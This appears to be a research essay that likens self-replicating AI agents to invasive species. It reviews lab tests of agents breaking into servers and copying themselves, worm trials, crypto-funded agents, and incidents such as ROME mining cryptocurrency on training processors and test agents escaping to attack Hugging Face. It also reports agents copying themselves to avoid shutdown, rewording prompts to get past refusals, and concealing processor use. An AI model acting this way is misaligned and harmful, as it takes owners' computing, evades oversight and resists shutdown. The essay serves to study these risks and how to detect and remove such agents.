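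A larger infested area makes eradication less likely to succeed and more expensive. In Tobin and colleagues' data, the odds of success fell by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase in area. If a program covering one square kilometer had an 80% chance of success, one covering 1,000 would have about a 65% chance. The estimated cost would rise from about $0.6 million to $10 million in 2005 dollars. Pluess and colleagues found a threshold at about 49 square kilometers, with 67% of campaigns succeeding below it and 33% above.

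They also found that campaigns tended to succeed if they began within about four years of a species' arrival or detection. For large infestations, starting within 11 months of discovery raised the success rate from 15% to 47%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about area, because the team's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns found that only the infestation's extent had a statistically significant effect.

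Hidden species are much harder to remove. Tobin and colleagues found that the odds of eradication were about eight times as high for species that are easy to detect, often because scented traps attract them. The odds for insects that bore into wood were about one-fifteenth of those for insects that eat leaves or fruit. An agent that concealed its processor use would also be harder to remove than one that left obvious traces, even if it were no better at copying itself.

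An invading species can sometimes be eradicated without killing every individual. In small populations, animals may fail to find mates or to overcome a host's defenses, so the last survivors die out on their own. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to records of isolated gypsy moth populations. They found that treatments that killed more than 80% of the moths could easily eradicate populations that were small to begin with. This helps explain why one or two aerial sprayings have worked against sparse populations, even though spraying kills at most about 95% of the moths.

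Managers can also make it harder for a small population to recover. Releasing sterile males or filling the air with a synthetic mating scent lowers the chance that a female finds a fertile mate. Blocking the channels that agents use to coordinate might have a similar effect, but only on agents that depend on one another. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, removing 60% of 1,000 cooperating agents would leave 400, below the critical size of 463, so those 400 would tend to disappear too.

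Agents that copy themselves alone have no such threshold, and only bad luck could finish off the survivors. If each starts copies and stops at constant rates, the chance that n agents all die out without further intervention is

(1/R0)ⁿ

With an R0 of 2, three surviving agents have a 12.5% chance of dying out, but 50 have practically none. Removing 95% of 1,000 such agents would leave 50, so it would only delay their return.

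It can be hard to know when eradication is complete. Under a common international convention, officials may declare success if suitable surveys find no insects for two or three generations. *The failure of success* argues that such easily met criteria led California to declare the oriental fruit fly eradicated too early. The fly kept returning to many of the same areas at ever shorter intervals. If agents copied themselves daily, an equivalent rule would require only two or three days without a detection, even though computer worms have persisted for years. People eradicating invasive plants also have to consider seeds that can lie dormant in the soil. A stored copy of an agent's weights is more like a seed than an insect, because someone could restart the agent long after the last running copy had stopped.

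### A habitat with many owners

The main reason to expect agents to have a harder time than living invaders is that computing infrastructure has owners who can change it quickly. They can patch software, replace stolen credentials or require proof of identity before renting out a server, whereas nobody can redesign a forest within a week of a new beetle's arrival. A lag phase that would give a species time to adapt could therefore give owners time to change the conditions on which agents depend.

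Each owner can redesign only part of the infrastructure. In the eradication campaigns that Pluess and colleagues studied, 92% of those confined to greenhouses succeeded. A greenhouse has clear boundaries, and its owner has valuable crops to protect. A cloud company's internal network has similar advantages. The wider internet is more like open country divided among thousands of landowners, where invaders can spread from one neglected property to the rest.

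International campaigns did relatively well, and Pluess and colleagues tentatively attribute this to cooperation across borders. But there were only 11 of them, mostly against high-priority pests that probably received more money. Coordination plausibly helps, but the researchers could not test its effect directly because participants said it worked well in 120 of the 148 campaigns where they rated it.

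Owners may also disagree about whether a newcomer should leave. Ornamental plants become invasive disproportionately often, partly because gardeners tend them and plant them repeatedly. The gardener gets the flowers, while a neighboring farmer may have to pay for weeding. A cloud company could likewise welcome agents that pay for their computing, even if those agents sent copies to break into other companies' machines. The cloud company's own removal test would show a mutualistic relation, and it would have little reason to help the other companies remove the agents.

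## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves or compete for resources

Researchers have no past invasions by self-sustaining agents to study, but they can tell an AI agent to copy itself to another machine and see how far it gets. Early tests measured the necessary skills one at a time. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, tested four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

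Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This is a low standard, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries would meet it. Models could start cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. A self-sustaining agent that rented its computing honestly would need to do both.

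### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They counted a trial as a success only if the agent produced a separate running copy with all of the original agent's functions. They mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy that calls a model hosted by a company stops working when the company switches that model off.

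Researchers gave each of 32 models ten trials in which they told it to copy itself to a machine it could access, but not how. Eleven models succeeded at least once, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters. Some of the other 21 models may also have had the ability, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten trials in a row.

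Pan and colleagues also saw agents shut down other programs that got in their way. On a machine that someone else was using, this would harm the host before the copy had started.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research added a break-in to the task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each agent to get into a server with one planted security flaw and install a working model and agent program there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

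| Model making the attempt | Model it installed | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
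| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how often it installed a different model. The new agent would run on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs, so the high rate would last for one generation. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B scored the same, but their scores are also hard to compare because Qwen3.6-27B had a much smaller model to install.

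Whether to count refusals depends on who launches the agent. The rates that exclude refusals better fit someone who wants to spread it, because that person would look for a prompt that the model accepted. Air and colleagues found that rewording the request could get around refusals.

All three Claude models gained full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they did not refuse, but their success rates ranged from 6% to 81%. Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 almost entirely by being better at installing the model and getting it to run. The target was too easy to show whether the newer model was also better at breaking in.

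The researchers then used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 9% in the second generation and 6% in the third. If each agent made only one attempt, about one starting run in 930 would produce three generations of copies. In another test, the researchers launched Qwen3.6-27B once, and it copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that repeated copying is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

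### A worm that plans its own attacks

Agents that can retry may spread widely even if most attempts fail. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm driven by an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In 15 trials of seven days each, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

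Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, whereas this one worked out an attack for each machine. It made 954 attempts, identified the right flaw in 785, gained control in 346 and started a new copy in 306 (32%). Other copies could try again where one had failed, but an average of 12 or 13 machines were still free of the worm after a week, even though every machine had at least one planted flaw.

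Three machines had flaws made public only after the model's training ended. When the researchers gave the worm access to published information about them, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners would therefore have to patch newly published flaws before the worm could use them.

In the 15 trials, a shared pool of graphics processors ran the model for all copies of the worm, because Guan and colleagues had too few processors to equip every simulated network. The trials therefore measured how widely the worm could spread when computing was reliably available, not whether it could supply its own. The researchers acknowledge that the trials may overstate its speed. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a machine with a suitable processor in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

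Only five of the 33 machines represented computers able to run the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, since copies can send their requests to any surviving machine that runs the model. But in a real network like this one, an owner who cleaned those five machines would leave the other copies unable to plan, unless the attacker still ran the model elsewhere.

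### Cheap devices in people's homes

Anthropic researchers looked at whether agents could do without powerful servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. The closed models in Palisade's tests also installed a different model.

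The researchers themselves also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues described uses 5 million tokens a day, so it would need about 150 such groups, or more than 2,200 boxes. A slower agent could run on fewer boxes, but each plan would take much longer.

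Even a huge botnet of these television boxes would provide modest computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that two million devices, about as many as a botnet called Kimwolf once infected, could run 133,000 copies at once, with the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, a type of data center processor. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour. An agent with a good income would therefore have little reason to steal two million boxes for their computing power, but it might still want them because nobody could turn them all off at once.

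In a third experiment, Zhou and Freeman put a worm into a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The model directed the copying from a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, so reaching a device did not give the worm another place to run the model.

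Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for later copies. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). A population of agents could improve this way without any change to its weights, because later copies would inherit what earlier ones had learned, so a test of the first generation alone might underestimate how fast the population would grow.

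The researchers expect self-copying agents to spread slowly on such devices, taking days to double in number. They forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying agents may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

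### What the researchers supplied

Four teams tried complete copying, and in all of their main tests people told the agents to copy or spread. The tests differed in how much else the agents had to do.

| Study | Barrier to entering the target | What the agent installed | Where the model in charge ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | None, because the agent already had access | A full copy of itself | With the original agent |
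| Air and colleagues | One simple planted flaw | Itself, or Qwen3.5-122B if the agent used a closed model | With the original agent, or on its developer's servers |
| Guan and colleagues | At least one planted flaw on each machine | A copy of the worm's program | On a shared pool of processors |
| Zhou and Freeman, simulated network | None, because no login was needed | A smaller model | On a separate server |

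Pan and colleagues set the strictest standard for what counted as a copy, but their test did not include a break-in. Guan and colleagues tested more varied break-ins but guaranteed their worm a supply of computing. No test combined a full copy, its own computing and a well-defended network. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm special tools for starting copies, because the model had often made errors without them. With these tools, the worm succeeded in starting copies on 88% of the machines it controlled, so that figure depends on human engineering as well as the model's ability.

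Critics made similar points about the Anthropic study. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines unlocked. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged that the open access made their result an upper bound on real-world success. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

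Kurtzer's objection is strong against any claim that the network test demonstrated a self-sustaining agent. It is weaker against the finding on eight of nine hardware types, which concerned installation rather than breaking in. Unfamiliar hardware is a real obstacle for a worm, and the small model overcame it on most of the devices.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He told *The Guardian*, in comments reproduced in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the research had value but that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked firewalls and intrusion detection, and that real websites rarely expose login details as these targets did. They say their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in.

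Copying a large model may also be easy to notice. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving one across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. That would help an agent hide in an AI company, but much less in a dentist's office, which probably also lacks a suitable processor.

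David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the Guan worm study, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that every machine in their network was vulnerable and that it had no antivirus program, active firewall or monitoring system. They argue that these limits do not change their core finding that the worm's reasoning, copying and theft of computing form a self-sustaining process. But a process sustains itself only if it replaces its losses, and their trials had no machine owners who could cause losses by removing the worm.

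### Whether agents would copy themselves unprompted

The success rates measure whether agents can copy themselves, not how often they would try to on their own initiative. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite another study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

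They also report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as measured ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The results are compatible because the attempts came from scenarios that gave models a reason to copy themselves. How often deployed agents would face such situations is unknown. A person could also tell an agent to spread, and its own motives would then matter much less.

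### Why a copying success rate is not a growth rate

An agent population grows only if R0 is above one, and the success rate is just one of the quantities that determine R0. For agents that break into servers, a simple version is

R0 = attempts per day × share of targets that are suitable × success rate × average days a copy lasts

A server is suitable if it is as easy to enter as the laboratory's targets and can run the model. Suppose an agent makes one attempt an hour, lasts ten days and has Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three on suitable servers. Its R0 is 80 times the share of the servers it tries that are suitable, so the population grows only if that share exceeds 1.25%. If owners remove copies after one day on average, the share has to exceed 12.5%.

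Palisade's tests measured only the success rate in this formula. Air and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable servers that have suitable processors and that current models can break into. Their agents did not have to search for servers because the prompt named the target.

None of the four studies measured how quickly real defenders would remove the copies. Air and colleagues note that one round of copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. This suggests that a successful agent could make several copies before anyone noticed. However, the copying time does not include the search for a target, and half of all intrusions are detected in less than ten days. A copy that occupies an expensive processor may also be noticed sooner than an ordinary intruder.

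The results from the 33-machine network do not give an R0 either. An average trial ended with 21.4 agents, including the original. Together they had made 20.4 copies, or 0.95 each. This figure would be close to one in any trial that started with one agent and ended with many, however long it lasted. The formula β/γ cannot be used because nobody removed any agents, so γ was zero.

Guan and colleagues found that the number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then more slowly. If every copy had added new ones at a constant rate, growth would have been exponential until free machines became scarce. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth, and the more difficult machines took repeated attempts. Either way, we cannot extrapolate from the early growth to the whole internet.

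The doubling time for household devices is more useful because it lets us estimate how much removal would stop the spread. If copies doubled every three days without any removal, owners would have to remove about 23% of them a day to keep the number steady. If they doubled every six days, 12% would be enough. Owners of television boxes probably inspect them less often than companies inspect their servers, so even slow growth could outpace removal.

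Researchers could add a defending team that does not know when the agents will arrive, then measure how long each copy lasts and whether it returns after the defenders clean its machine. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines, but their trial had no defenders, so it did not test this ability.

### What a copy would cost its host

These studies counted copies but did not measure how the copying would affect the machines' owners. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, so a copy that occupied the processor for ten days would use roughly $240 to $480 worth of computing. The owner would lose that much only if the processor would otherwise have been in use.

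An agent running on a television box would cost the owner much less. If it made the box draw five extra watts all day, it would use 0.12 kilowatt-hours, or about two cents' worth at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner might notice only that films stuttered. By the removal test, the agent would be a mild parasite on each household. But it would need many households, and a worm that kept searching for more could also burden the networks they shared.

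The copies in the laboratory studies did nothing for their hosts and didn't pay for the computing power they used, so we can't learn from these studies whether a mutualistic agent could spread. No team gave agents a choice between buying computing power and stealing it.

### When agents share and when they attack

Copies of the Guan worm cooperated by reserving targets, so that two copies would not attack the same machine, and by sharing stolen passwords and computing power. The researchers had built this cooperation into the software, so it is not evidence that agents would choose to share. But it does show how copies from one lineage could avoid the wasteful competition that makes unrelated parasites more harmful to their hosts.

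Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a simulation resembling Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Each agent used up energy and died when it had none left. Agents could choose to gather energy, give it away, reproduce or attack others, and the researchers did not tell them to survive.

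When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. When it was extremely scarce, agents running on some of the models killed others for their energy, and those running on the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. This suggests that an agent that treats others well when servers are cheap and plentiful might treat them differently during a shortage, even if its weights and instructions stayed the same.

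In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a deadly zone. Compliance fell from 100% without the danger to 33% with it. Some of this may be sensible, since an agent that dies on the way cannot deliver the treasure. But an agent might show the same reluctance when its owner wants to shut it down.

The simulation is weak evidence about how agents would treat their hosts, because its agents took energy from one another and not from an owner who could remove them. The models may also have been acting out a role suggested by a story about hunger and death. A stronger test would give agents real computing budgets, access to a neighbor's unused allowance, and an owner who sometimes reviewed their spending.

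## Agents already in use that pay for computing or take it

Outside the laboratory, developers have given agents real money and let them buy their own computing. These agents usually hold a *wallet*, a secret key that controls a digital currency account, which lets them pay for a server without a bank account. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet provides automation but not autonomy, since an administrator can still shut down the server the agent runs on. The agent also needs income, and so far most of the money in these wallets has come from sponsors and speculators.

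### Agents that live on a sponsor's money

In February 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen released Automaton, free software for running an agent that must earn the money it spends on computing. The project's own description, Conway Research's *automaton*, gives the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that the software wakes the agent at intervals and checks its balance and tasks. The agent spends less when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and model use from a service called Conway Cloud, which accepts digital dollars and requires no account or proof of identity.

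Wen said that thousands of these agents were running within days, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. This shows demand for computing, but not that the agents could pay for it. Wen was reselling computing to the agents if their wallets held customers' money; otherwise, he and the people who launched them were subsidizing them. He was vague about which ways of earning worked, and Christopher wrote that the service's ability to operate at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified". CryptoGuide's *Web 4.0 Agent Economy* says that early users funded agents in the hope of receiving tokens later, so some of the money was probably a bet on the project.

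One Automaton agent, which calls itself Fortune Cat, published *Surviving as an AI Agent* under the name Tiphis after more than 230 hours of operation. In the article, it reports a balance of $7.61 and lists four ways to earn money, but it does not state its income and ends by asking for tips. Fortune Cat had also started 371 "child" agents, all of which had stopped. They were short-lived workers that did parts of its tasks, so Crawley and Tanaka would probably count most of them as parts of one agent rather than offspring.

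The finances of OpenLife, an experiment in Japan, are better documented. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that started with $600 each and had no assigned task except to keep themselves running. None earned enough to do so, and from May 9 the researchers kept them running on an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on its 85th day, an agent named Sami sold a short book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of one day's allowance. The researchers call this the first income any of the agents earned on its own.

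They give two reasons for the shortfall. Websites asked for phone numbers and other evidence that a user is human, which left the agents few ways to sell anything. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work than at doing work they were given.

Sami's own figures differ from the researchers'. The samiopenlife blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports a budget of $30 a day and a single $50 contract to build a bot. Even by this account, income covered about 2% of costs. Two publishing platforms had closed Sami's accounts, and a marketplace for agents had rejected all its bids. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a more striking account, in which five agents shut down and Sami survived as a freelancer. The researchers' record, which runs to mid-June, instead shows that an allowance supported the agents.

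OpenLife also gives some evidence of how agents behave when money is short. In late April the researchers removed a standard instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment afterwards, although two of them had earlier seen simulated agents kill one another for energy. But the allowance began only about two weeks after the instruction was removed, and the agents worked under supervision throughout. The only reported danger to their host came when one agent carelessly ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it.

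Two smaller tests had similar results. agenthustler, in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, reports $6.74 from an agent's first 41 days. In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and $21.50 in digital dollars and told it to pay for itself. According to a funding appeal, Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, it made $1.11 in a month, while the server cost about $10 a day, or roughly 270 times as much. (The appeal puts the gap at 125 times, which does not fit its own figures.)

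The developer in Poland also measured demand, using a registry of services that agents can pay for automatically. On August 21 it listed 15,155 offers, with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. A single seller of gift cards accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. The remaining $10,000 or so would have covered the server bills of at most about 34 agents like this one, assuming they had made all of those sales and had no other costs.

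EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* says that agents already earn income and pay their own bills, citing a cartoonist agent that EigenCloud built. To support that claim, a company would have to publish the agent's income from customers alongside all its costs, including any the company paid. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) reviewed 40 agent products in use and concluded that today's agents are not yet true autonomous economic actors. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (August 2026) described a new way to charge an agent for every cycle it runs, but acknowledged that an agent that also earns enough to cover its costs was "not yet realised".

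### Agents that live on speculation

The agents with the most money got it from investors and traders. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency associated with the chatbot, later peaked at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025). That valuation is the price of the latest trades multiplied by the number of coins, so it is far more than the chatbot, or anyone else, could have spent.

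Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun, a project that came closer to a self-sustaining population. Each agent issued its own token, promoted it on social media and used the proceeds to rent computing. An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token didn't reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, had to delete itself.

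| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The population grew for two generations and then shrank. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to rent a $2-an-hour processor for more than six years if the holdings kept their value. It nearly fits the definition of a self-sustaining agent, since its money came from traders who come and go, not from a fixed sponsor. But its developers could still switch it off, and they had rewritten the launch procedure to protect new agents from traders who bought up tokens as soon as they were issued.

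The agents rented their computing from Phala Network, whose team had developed the project. Phala presumably gained from the rent, so by the removal test the agents' relation with the owner of the machines looks mutualistic. The cost fell on traders who bought tokens that later lost their value, and their losses could be large even though every server bill was paid. These losses also made the agents' income unreliable, because it depended on market sentiment rather than on how useful the agents were. Qu and colleagues found that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of money, usually joke tokens.

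### What it would take to break even

Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a processor at $2 an hour would cost $336 a week, or $1,440 for 30 days, before storage, tools and fees. They also cite a model whose developer reports running costs of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, which $200 would cover. But the agent might not earn as much the next week, especially if the platform restricts automated blog posts.

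Freelance projects are another possible source of income. The 2.5% success rate that Qu and colleagues cite from the Remote Labor Index dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how newer models would perform. But even a much higher rate would not guarantee a profit.

To work out the profit, we also need to know the price of a job, the cost of an attempt and the number of jobs. If an agent completes a share s of its jobs, each job pays P and each attempt costs c in tools and fees, it covers its rent after

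1,440/(sP − c)

attempts a month. In this illustration, each attempt costs $10, and the 20% and 40% success rates are assumptions:

| Share of jobs completed | Pay per job | Average gain per attempt | Attempts needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $100 | −$7.50 | Never breaks even |
| 20% | $100 | $10.00 | 144 |
| 40% | $100 | $30.00 | 48 |
| 40% | $20 | −$2.00 | Never breaks even |

The last row matters because agents that can do a job cheaply will also drive down the price of that job. A customer who can use Claude directly has little reason to pay an independent agent much more than that agent costs to run.

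In the index, the agent also receives its projects, while a freelancer has to find them. The agent in Poland made 50 submissions to contests and paid tasks. None were rejected and two came first, one of them against 128 people, but the agent earned only $1.11. Identity checks, bad reviews and refunds would reduce income further. But an agent could beat its average score by taking only the kinds of work it does well. It could also rent the processor only when it had a job. If each attempt in the third row took three hours, the agent would pay $6 in rent and gain $24 per attempt, so its main problem would be finding customers.

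The $1,440 figure also assumes that the agent runs an open-weight model. An agent that used a closed model such as Claude would instead pay for each token, and Anthropic could close its account.

As long as honest work pays less than computing costs, an agent that must support itself has a reason to make someone else pay. People already sell stolen model access at a discount, and an agent using it might be able to keep running on even a small income. The agents most likely to survive without a sponsor could then be those that harm their hosts, even if most agents were willing to pay at first.

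### Processors diverted during training

At least one agent, ROME, has taken computing without anyone asking it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, which writes and runs code. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that ROME has 30 billion parameters.

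The agent used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it opened a connection to an outside computer that could bypass the firewall's protection. The researchers began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of it consistent with cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the agent's logs that it had started these actions itself.

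The agent's instructions did not include any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The researchers attribute the behavior to *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards an agent for successful results, and call the mining a side effect of the agent's use of tools. They do not explain how mining would have increased the agent's reward. They also do not say how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, or who would have received the coins.

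The host was worse off, since the mining slowed training and raised its cost. It is less clear whether the agent gained. It was already running on its developer's computers at the developer's expense, and there is no sign in the account that it could have spent the coins on more computing. So the incident meets only half of the definition of a parasitic relation, and it did not involve a self-sustaining agent. It does show that an agent can start taking computing without a criminal operator or an instruction to survive. The relation was also not stable once the host responded. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team tightened its restrictions on the model, and the team also trained it on examples of safe behavior.

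In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Those agents also ran on their developer's computers, so they were not self-sustaining.

### Whether unowned agents could matter

As of December 2026, there is no known record of a self-sustaining population of AI agents. Spore.fun produced five generations, but all the descendants died out. The OpenLife record ends in June and the one from Poland at the end of August, so neither shows what has happened since. People who study the subject disagree about whether agents without owners could ever become significant.

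Skeptics expect agents with owners to outcompete agents without them. A company can buy computing in bulk, use its best models before releasing them and keep an agent running through a month when it loses money. Suppose a job costs a company's agent $40 in computing and an unowned agent $50. If competition pushes the price down to $45, only the company's agent makes a profit. The skeptics also point out that a few companies control most large processors and can refuse to rent them. A larger group of agents would do more work but also leave more traces for those companies to find.

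Others think unowned agents would be hard to shut out. Many businesses rent out processors with few identity checks, and people around the world own powerful consumer processors. In laboratory tests, agents can already copy themselves to poorly defended servers. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are, not whether they exist. They say an agent doesn't need to make money constantly or from every kind of work, and that even a few agents could do disproportionate damage, as early botnets did.

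The two sides make different predictions:

| Event | If unowned agents stay marginal | If they are hard to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A provider closes an agent's accounts | The agent stops for good | Copies continue with other providers |
| Rental companies check identities more strictly | The number of agents falls and stays low | Agents move to laxer companies or stolen machines |
| Models improve | Owned agents take the new work | Some unowned agents cover their costs in narrow fields |
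| Computing becomes cheaper | Prices for agents' work fall just as fast | More agents can survive on a small income |

Both sides could be partly right. A few thousand unowned agents might last for years while using a negligible share of the world's processors, much as the Mozi botnet has lasted on neglected routers. Competition might also favor unowned agents that steal computing over those that pay for it. In the example, the agent that pays $50 for computing goes out of business at a price of $45, but one that steals it does not.

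The evidence so far favors the skeptics about earnings. It is much weaker on whether unowned agents would be hard to remove, because the agents in OpenLife and Poland had owners who could stop them at any time, and Spore.fun's descendants disappeared without anyone trying to remove them.

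## Signals that would tell the three relations apart

An owner who finds an unfamiliar agent on a server can delete it at once, but may then never learn whether it was doing harm. Comparing servers with and without the agent would show this, but takes time and many machines. Other signs are quicker to check but less conclusive.

### What to look for

| Signal | Parasitic | Indifferent | Mutualistic |
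|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and consent | The host bears the cost, usually without agreeing | The agent uses what would otherwise go to waste; the owner may not know | The agent pays or works for its place, and the owner agrees |
| Host's costs and performance after removal | Improve | Stay the same | Get worse |
| When the host becomes busy | The agent keeps running | It gives way at once | It gives way, or pays enough to make up for staying |
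| How it spreads | Mostly by breaking in | Through capacity that owners leave open | Owners deploy it or rent it space |
| Concealment | Common | Unnecessary, unless owners delete anything unfamiliar | Unnecessary, unless websites block agents that identify themselves |
| When computing becomes scarce | It takes more or moves to weaker hosts | It waits or stops | It keeps to its terms or leaves |

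The signal in the second row follows from the definitions of the three relations, so measuring it well would settle how the agent affects its host. The other signals are only evidence, and each is stronger evidence if it occurs much more often under one relation than under another.

Suppose an owner thinks an agent is equally likely to be indifferent or parasitic, then finds that it uses little processor time. If 90% of indifferent agents and 60% of parasitic ones use that little, the chance that it is indifferent rises only from 50% to 60%. Then suppose the owner gives the server a burst of urgent work, and the agent stops. If 95% of indifferent agents would stop but only 20% of parasitic ones, the chance rises to 88%. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent. A parasitic agent that tries to stay unnoticed might also use little processor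 time and stop when urgent work arrives.

### Signs that fit more than one relation

Low resource use is weak evidence of harmlessness because some mining malware already limits its processor use to avoid detection. An agent that uses 2% of a processor could still be copying the owner's passwords. Owners can at least make measurements of resource use harder to falsify by taking them outside the machine, for example from its power supply.

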